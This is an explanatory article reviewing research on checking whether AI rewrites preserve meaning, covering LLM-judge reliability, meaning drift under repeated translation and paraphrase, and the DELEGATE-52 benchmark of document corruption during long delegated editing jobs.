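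Rewording a judge's instructions can affect its verdicts, even when the change isn't meant to alter their meaning. *JudgeSense* (2026) found that this made judges less consistent on all four tasks it tested, with an average loss on its agreement score of 0.057 for factuality and 0.181 for coherence. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) also found low consistency between reworded prompts. It supported the prompts' equivalence partly with an average embedding similarity of 0.93, which is weak evidence because text with its meaning reversed can score higher. Human reviewers also judged the prompts equivalent, which is more convincing.

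### What judges miss

Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used two LLM judges to filter edited texts, then planted errors in edits that both had accepted. For each kind of error, the judges saw 50 examples from each of up to three sets of texts. The table shows how often both judges accepted the texts with planted errors.

| Planted error | Accepted by both judges |
|---|---|
| Person's occupation changed | 0% |
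| Opinion reversed | 6–8% |
| Opinion made stronger or weaker | 16–18% |
| Minor fact changed | 52–88% |

Klein's rule allowed minor changes of meaning, and some of the planted changes were trivial, so the last row is less alarming than it looks. The figures show how a judge performs when it is allowed to overlook small differences, not that it can't find them. The rule is unsuitable when every date and dose must be correct.

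The result also depended on using two judges. When used alone, one of them, gpt-oss-120b, accepted 58% to 68% of the changes in the strength of an opinion.

Judges can also check the wrong thing. *FACTWASH* (2026) studies software that saves notes from conversations and sometimes records hearsay as fact. A judge had to decide whether each note would mislead a later reader. On notes from a real system, it missed 14 of the 20 that a human had labelled misleading, often explaining that the "core fact" had survived. A more capable model did better but still missed some. The paper tested only one set of instructions for the judge, so better ones might have helped.

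In *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026), two judges checked sentences that models wrote from structured data. For T5-Large, an older model whose failures often garbled the whole output, each judge found 11 of the 14 unfaithful outputs. For Nemotron-3-Ultra, a newer model with subtler errors, one judge found one of the nine and the other found none. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that a judge's success at catching obvious errors is a poor predictor of its success at catching a good model's mistakes.

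LLM judges need to be asked separately to check for omissions. A judge asked only whether everything in a clinical note is true can reasonably approve a note that leaves out an allergy. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) examines a judge used for clinical notes, whose original instructions told it not to flag missing information. The researchers tested one version of the instructions without that rule and another that listed clinically significant omissions as errors.

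Judges can also be too strict. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) reports that judges marked down inferences for not being stated explicitly in the source, though people considered them accurate. The judges also gave top marks to some interpretations that echoed the source but said little. Such a judge might reject "I've made dishes that are much tastier than this one" as a rewrite of a complaint about a bland dish, because the criticism is only implied.

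### When a judge is useful

Language-model judges do well on simple comparisons. Klein compared their verdicts with human labels for 529 pairs of restaurant reviews. When judging whether both texts expressed the same opinion of the food or the service, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the majority of five crowdworkers in 92% of pairs, about as often as one worker agreed with the other four.

Automatic judges can also give reasonable averages. Baral's judge correlated with the law students' average rating of the insurance clauses at about 0.76, while an individual student's ratings correlated with the average of the others at about 0.60. In *DETECT* (2025), judges' ratings of meaning preservation in simplified German texts correlated with expert ratings at 0.77, but the judges gave scores between 40 and 100 to a cluster of texts that the experts scored below 20. Such errors may be tolerable when a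 researcher is comparing two systems over hundreds of texts, but not when a patient is reading one of the overrated texts.

Judges and people can accept similar shares of paraphrases but disagree about which ones to accept. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that three judges accepted 84% to 87% of paraphrased questions and that people accepted 83% of a sample. If a judge and a person each reject 15 of 100 paraphrases, they could disagree about as many as 30, because they might reject entirely different ones.

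Rejecting a rewrite if either of two judges flags it makes the check stricter. In Klein's test on the restaurant reviews, this rejected 84% of the edits that had failed to make the intended change, but also half of the correct ones. That is fine for a researcher who can generate more edits, but someone with one letter to send would have to check many false alarms.

A judge's input matters more than its price. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a judge that cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest one didn't make up for a missing source. Judges got nearly all the benefit of the source from about a tenth of it, the part closest to the claims. For news summaries, adding a reference summary to the source undid most of the improvement, probably because a good summary can differ from the reference.

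A user can also test the judge before relying on it. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) does this with texts altered so that the correct verdict reverses and with paraphrases that should leave the verdict unchanged. A useful test for a drug leaflet would include faithful rewordings as well as swapped doses and missing warnings, because a judge that rejects everything would pass a test containing only errors.

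### A sequence of checks for one rewrite

The cheapest checks should come first, because some errors don't require a model to find them:

1. **Decide what may change.** A simplified leaflet may explain a term, while a copyedited one may not.
2. **Look for a near-copy.** If the task was to reword the text, a very small edit distance suggests an insubstantial edit.
3. **Compare the details.** List the numbers, units, dates and names in both texts, then words such as "not", "must", "may", "all", "and" and "or". Investigate anything that appears in only one list.
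4. **Run NLI in both directions.** Compare matching sentences or short passages, and compare the rewrite's sentences with each other to look for self-contradictions.
5. **Ask an LLM judge specific questions.** Give it the relevant part of the source and ask separately about contradictions, additions, omissions and changes of certainty. Require a quotation from each text for every difference, and for an omission, a quotation of the missing words. If the judge has to say which text is more certain, run it in both orders, as Belem and colleagues did.
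6. **Have a person read the flagged passages.** For a contract or a medical instruction, they should read the whole rewrite.

The table applies the automatic checks to the drug instruction. The NLI and judge results are what these checks should produce, not results from an actual run.

| Check | Reversal | Faithful rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Near-copy | Possibly flagged | Passes |
| Numbers and names | Passes | Passes |
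| "Not", "must" and similar words | Passes | Flagged for "not" and "must" |
| NLI in both directions | Contradiction | Passes, unless "anyone" seems broader than "any participant" |
| Judge asked who must not get the drug | Contradiction | Passes |

The list of small words gives the wrong result for both rewrites, because "withhold" expresses a negative without using "not". The list is still worth including because it would catch a change from "must" to "should" or from "and" to "or", which other scores often miss. But no check should approve or reject a rewrite by itself.

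Different errors also need different checks. *MedFabric* (2026) planted one-word errors in medical answers and found that a changed number was relatively easy to detect, because the source either contains that number or doesn't. Switching "with" and "without" was the hardest error to detect, since both versions read equally well.

Long texts should be checked in short sections. In *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement* (2026), none of 28 rewrites of whole research papers passed the checks. Some changed hedges, and others presented planned work as finished. The researchers then switched to editing and checking one paragraph at a time, and about 70% of one group of paragraph edits passed.

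One of the researchers then reviewed 79 rewrites that had passed and found all of them valid. Even if those were a random sample, the true error rate could be almost 4%. The researchers acknowledge that none of their checks estimates how many errors in natural edits go undetected. Planted errors can't provide that estimate, because a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. People therefore also need to read a random sample of the rewrites that passed.

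## Repeated rewriting and long editing jobs

A rewrite often becomes the source for another rewrite. Someone might ask a model to shorten a report, then make it more formal, then adapt it for customers. If the first rewrite changes a date from 3 May to 5 May, later rewrites that are faithful to their source will repeat the wrong date, and comparing each one with the version before it won't reveal the error.

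Small error rates matter more when a text is rewritten repeatedly. If each rewrite has a 1% chance of changing a particular fact, and changed facts never change back, the fact survives n rewrites with probability 0.99ⁿ. That is 82% after 20 rewrites and 37% after 100.

Even if each version is checked against the previous one, the meaning can drift from the source. If A entails B and B entails C, then A entails C, but the looser "most likely true" standard doesn't carry through a chain this way. If each of ten rewrites has a 95% chance of being true given the version before it, the last may have only about a 60% chance of being true given the source (0.95¹⁰). Belem and colleagues' X-ray sentences, which grow more certain, are an example. The simplest protection is to keep the source and compare every version with it.

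### A hundred translations there and back

Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The table summarizes how the item changed when Llama-3.1-8B translated it into Thai and back.

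| Round | English text |
|---|---|
| 2 | A stone slab falls off the lorry and damages a car worth up to £50,000 |
| 10 | A bus gets a $50,000 fine after a rock falls off it and forces cars off the road |
| 50 | A bus gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion |
| 100 | A small car gets $50,000 in compensation after a rock hits it and causes an explosion |

The value of the car became a fine and then a payment, and the vehicle that caused the accident became its victim. The last version is a little odd, but nothing in it suggests that the original was about a lorry driver's fine.

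The study used 150 passages from each of three collections (news, books and film scripts). At each round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet split the English text into small claims and checked them against the original. Accuracy fell for all six languages, least with French, German and Dutch and most with Thai. For news, Llama's accuracy score changed by an average of −0.004 with French and −0.018 with Thai, and Mistral-7B's by −0.007 with French and −0.038 with Thai.

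These figures are useful only for comparing languages. If the score runs from 0 to 1, losses of 0.018 per round would add up to more than the whole scale after 56 rounds, so the figures can't be average losses per round over all 100 rounds.

The lorry story is also close to a worst case. Both models are small and old, and much of the damage with Thai may occur because they handle Thai poorly, which isn't a problem when rephrasing a text in English. Mohamed and colleagues report that less random output and stricter prompts reduced the distortion but didn't prevent it.

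### Paraphrases that settle into a cycle

Text that is paraphrased repeatedly in one language doesn't necessarily keep drifting. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences 15 times in a row. The models tended to alternate between two forms, so that each paraphrase resembled the one from two rounds earlier. The researchers had expected the wording to become more and more varied.

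In one example, the original sentence describes the filibuster as a way to stop 51 senators from "steamrolling the opposition". By the seventh round, GPT-4o-mini had changed this to "dominating the minority". The model then cycled between two of its own wordings, changing "dominating" to "overpowering" in the eighth round and back again in the ninth. The eighth round also turned "a majority" into "a simple majority", and the ninth kept "simple".

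To measure the pattern, the researchers calculated

τ = 1 − (1/(M − 2)) Σ d(Tᵢ, Tᵢ₋₂)

where M is the number of rounds, Tᵢ is the text after round i, and d is the normalized edit distance. The sum runs from i = 3 to M. A perfect two-step cycle gives τ = 1. The score was 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B.

A model that returned its input unchanged would also get τ = 1, so a high score alone doesn't establish a cycle. Better evidence comes from comparing every round with every other, which showed that even-numbered rounds resembled each other more than they resembled odd-numbered ones.

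The cycle persisted when the researchers switched at random between four prompts, and when they alternated between four models. It also appeared in other tasks, with τ at 0.86 for polishing, 0.87 for translation and 0.65 for making informal text formal. Wang and colleagues suggest that cycles arise when a task is easy to reverse, as paraphrasing is, because a paraphrase of a paraphrase can be the original text. As the rounds went on, each new version also became easier for the models to predict from the previous one, and the candidates they produced became less varied.

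A cycle limits further damage but doesn't repair earlier damage. If a hedge disappears in the second round, both recurring versions may lack it. The researchers found that models with stronger cycles kept more of the meaning, but they measured this by embedding similarity, which can miss a reversal of meaning.

### How DELEGATE-52 works

Real jobs rarely consist of the same request repeated 15 times. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, April 2026) tested models on a series of different edits to one document. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 work environments from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes, fiction, music notation and crystallography. Each environment contains a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the edits don't need.

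The second edit in each pair should undo the first. In one pair, the model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files into one ledger in date order. If it does both perfectly, the result matches the original ledger, so the researchers can score it without writing a correct answer for every edit. If an edit would destroy information, such as the order of a document's sections, the researchers can instruct the model to record it in an extra file.

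Each edit happens in a new session, so the model doesn't see earlier versions. The main test has ten round trips, or 20 interactions. Most environments have fewer than ten pairs of edits, so some pairs repeat towards the end.

For every field, the researchers wrote software that parses the document into its parts and compares them with the original's. A recipe's score, for example, depends 40% on the ingredients, 40% on the steps and 20% on the tips. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg doesn't. Written as a formula, the score after k interactions is

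RS@k = sim(s, ŝ)

where s is the original document, ŝ is the version after k/2 round trips, and sim is the similarity function for that field.

A recipe that lost all its tips and nothing else would score 80%, however long the tips were, so a score of 75% doesn't mean that a quarter of the words are wrong. Scores also depend on how strict each field's parser is. The researchers tried to limit this effect by deleting parts of documents and checking that the scores fell in proportion.

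### Generic scores for the same documents

Laban and colleagues also compared their scores with generic ones on 9,851 reconstructed documents. Of the generic scores, those from an LLM judge using GPT-5.4 agreed with theirs most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.63. ROUGE-L, which looks for shared sequences of words, did almost as well at 0.62.

Much of that agreement came from easy cases, such as documents that had lost most of their text. Among documents within 20% of the original's length, the judge's correlation fell to 0.47, which means its ranking accounts for only about 22% of the variation in the other ranking (0.47²). The correlations for edit distance and ROUGE-L were about 0.40. BERTScore's was the lowest, at 0.28, probably because it processes only the first 512 tokens.

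Word-based scores were too low for documents with harmless changes of wording, while scores from embeddings and LLM judges were too high for documents that looked right but contained serious mistakes.

The comparison assumes that the parsing scores are correct. A low correlation shows only that the two methods disagree, and human ratings would be needed to show which is right. But a parser that reads every amount in a ledger has an obvious advantage over a judge that gives the whole ledger one score.

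### What the models lost

None of the 19 models kept its documents intact on average. The table shows some of the scores, and its last column shows what would remain if every round trip had lost the same proportion as the first.

| Model | 1 round trip | 5 round trips | 10 round trips | 10 at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 55.0% |
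| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 39.4% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 0.04% |

The top three models lost an average of 25%, and the average loss across all 19 was 50%. A short test would have predicted these results poorly. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after one round trip but were 16 points apart after ten.

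The researchers called a model "ready" for a field if it still scored at least 98% at the end. Python code was the only field for which most models, 17 of the 19, were ready. Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in 11 of the 52 fields.

In single round trips, GPT-5.2 averaged 97.3% for science and engineering documents and 89.9% for everyday ones. Its scores were slightly higher for repetitive documents and slightly lower for those that read like natural language. Edits that reorganized the whole document, such as splitting and merging it, tended to cause more damage than local changes.

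### Why the losses slow down

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.8% after one round trip. If it had lost the same proportion each time, it would have scored 0.968¹⁰, or about 72%, after ten. It scored 80.9%, and all 19 models scored higher than this calculation gives. The losses were therefore not both independent and equally likely for every document and edit.

One reason is that some documents are harder than others. Suppose a quarter of the documents lose 12.8% in every round trip and the rest lose nothing. The average loss in the first round trip is 3.2%, the same as Gemini's, but an average of about 81% remains after ten round trips. These proportions are invented to illustrate how the average loss can be low when a few documents are badly damaged and most are not.

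Repeated edits are another reason scores differ from what a constant rate would give. The first five round trips always use different edits, because every environment has at least five. Over those round trips, Gemini's score was close to the constant-rate figure (86.6% against 85.0%), and most of its gap appeared later, when edits began to repeat. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 already had gaps of about five points after the first five round trips, so repetition can't explain all of their gaps.

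A separate experiment supports this explanation. GPT-5.4 finished at 87.1% when it repeated a single pair of edits ten times, but at 66.9% when it rotated through different pairs on the same documents. This fits the paraphrasing study, since a model that repeats one reversible task can settle into a stable pattern, while each new kind of edit can introduce a new kind of mistake. Laban and colleagues expect that ten different edits per document would have caused larger losses than they reported.

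A few large failures caused most of the damage. The researchers counted a failure as critical if a single round trip lowered the score by at least ten points, and these failures made up 81% to 97% of all losses, depending on the model. Smaller losses added up to only about three to eight points per run, for strong and weak models alike. The best models did better mainly because they had fewer critical failures and had them later.

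These failures were also clustered. Claude Opus 4.6 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.7% of runs. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 77% of runs would have had at least one critical failure by the end, but only 49.7% did.

Spot checks can therefore be misleading, because a document may remain almost intact through several edits and then lose a large part of its content in the next one.

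### Deleted and altered content

Weaker models mostly deleted content, while stronger ones mostly altered it. To separate the two, the researchers counted elements such as ledger entries before and after editing, in 38 fields where such counts make sense. If n is the number of elements in the original, m is the number in the new version and s is the score, then

coverage = min(m/n, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

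alteration = coverage − s

Suppose a ledger goes from 20 entries to 18 and scores 0.75. Its coverage is 18/20, or 0.90, so 10 of the 25 points lost count as deletion and the other 15 as alteration.

By this measure, deletion explained 70% to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22% to 27% for the two Claude models. Alterations are harder for a user to notice than deletions. For example, a user would quickly see that half of a ledger is missing, but could easily overlook several wrong amounts in a ledger with the right number of entries.

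The contrast may be smaller than these figures suggest. If a model deletes one entry and invents another, the number of entries stays the same and the whole loss counts as alteration. When the researchers labelled individual failures by type, deletion made up between 28% (Claude Opus 4.6) and 43% (GPT-4o and GPT-5 Chat) of them. By this measure, alteration was more common than deletion for every model, including the weak ones.

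### Tools, length and irrelevant files

In the main test, the models had to write out the whole edited document. The researchers also gave four GPT models tools for reading files, writing files and running code. All four did worse with the tools, by an average of six points after 20 interactions, even though a program can change one line without altering the others. GPT-5.4 did best, but its score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%.

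The models often didn't use the tools in the way that would have protected the text. GPT-4.1 ran code for only 10% of its edits and usually wrote the files out itself, while GPT-5.4 ran code for 45%. The researchers also avoided tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet, so the test leaves out some of the jobs where tools help most.

Longer documents lost a larger share of their content, and the difference grew with each round. After 20 interactions, GPT-5.4 had kept 91.4% of the content of documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% for documents of about 10,000. The experiment used just five documents at each length, all lists such as calendars and playlists, so the effect could differ for essays.

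Removing the irrelevant files raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten. Extending the job to 100 interactions lowered its score to 58.7%, although the losses slowed as the edits repeated.

### Objections to the test

A model that returned the document unchanged both times would get a perfect score, because the result would match the original. To check for this, the researchers had GPT-5.4 classify 12,409 individual edits by whether the model had tried to follow the instruction. It classified 93.8% as full or partial attempts, and 3.0% as cases where the model returned the document unchanged, returned almost nothing or produced unrelated text. Even among the documents with the lowest scores, it classified 82.3% of the edits as real attempts.

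The check also found that the models only partly completed 16.7% of edits. A partly completed edit is easier to undo, so the scores may overstate the models' ability. The judge was one of the models under test, but deciding whether a model attempted an edit is easier than deciding whether it succeeded.

People also rarely ask a model to undo its work. Each round trip contains two edits, so Gemini's 3.2% loss in the first round trip comes to about 1.6% per edit if both caused equal loss. Ten ordinary edits might therefore lose about as much as five round trips. But the test can't show which edit caused a loss, and undoing an edit may be harder than making it.

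The design can hide errors as well as add them, so a high score shows that the content survived but not that the edits were good. For example, a model that converted a ledger from dollars to euros at the wrong rate, then back at the same rate, would get full marks even though the euro figures were wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that the set of tools was basic. Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), published in May in reply to discussion of the paper, describes the benchmark as a stress test for work with little human checking, not a measure of how useful models are overall. Microsoft Research also says that commercial systems can reduce the losses with repeated checks and specialized tools. That is plausible, but the reply gives no measurements of how much they help.

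### Newer models and ordinary work

The newest models in the study date from about March 2026, so the scores shouldn't be applied to current ones. Progress had been fast, as a November 2024 version of GPT-4o kept 14.7% after 20 interactions and GPT-5.4 kept 71.5% 16 months later. Later studies of models at work don't repeat the test, but some answer the objection that undoing edits is an artificial task.

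Coding gives the most reassuring results. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Hu (2026) examined 7,660 successful fixes by 18 models. Hu removed each block of a fix in turn, reran the tests, and counted the block as unneeded if they still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software problems, 11% of the models' blocks of code were unneeded, and 89% of those changed what the program did. Human developers did slightly worse on the same measure. These results agree with the good results for Python in DELEGATE-52, although each fix was a single job rather than a long series.

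When asked to check its own changes, a model found only 36% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code it flagged was needed. Microsoft Research's repeated checks would have to do better than that to prevent most losses.

Models did worse at passing on other people's statements. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Su, 2026) tested systems in which one model writes a final answer from material supplied by others. In a simulated parliamentary inquiry, the models dropped witnesses' stated limitations from up to 65% of the claims they cited. After one handover, a witness who was sure of only part of an account could therefore appear to vouch for all of it. Prompts that spelled out the model's duties reduced these failures but didn't eliminate them.

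Two document-editing benchmarks produced results consistent with DELEGATE-52's without using its undo tasks. *DocOps* (2026) reports that agents did substantially worse when a job required them to keep track of earlier steps and preserve a file's structure. *WordEval* (2026), which tests edits to Word documents, found failures that a comparison of the visible text would miss. It also warns that high scores on its controlled tasks don't imply safe behaviour in long jobs.

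The most recent models still make mistakes over a long workday. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated nine-hour workdays. A day counted as solved only if the model met every responsibility and did nothing prohibited. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, while 13 models solved fewer than 20%.

Such a strict standard makes small failure rates look large. If each day had 20 independent responsibilities, a model that solved 69.6% of days would be succeeding at 98.2% of its responsibilities. The test also covers planning and working with colleagues, so a failed day doesn't necessarily mean a document was damaged.
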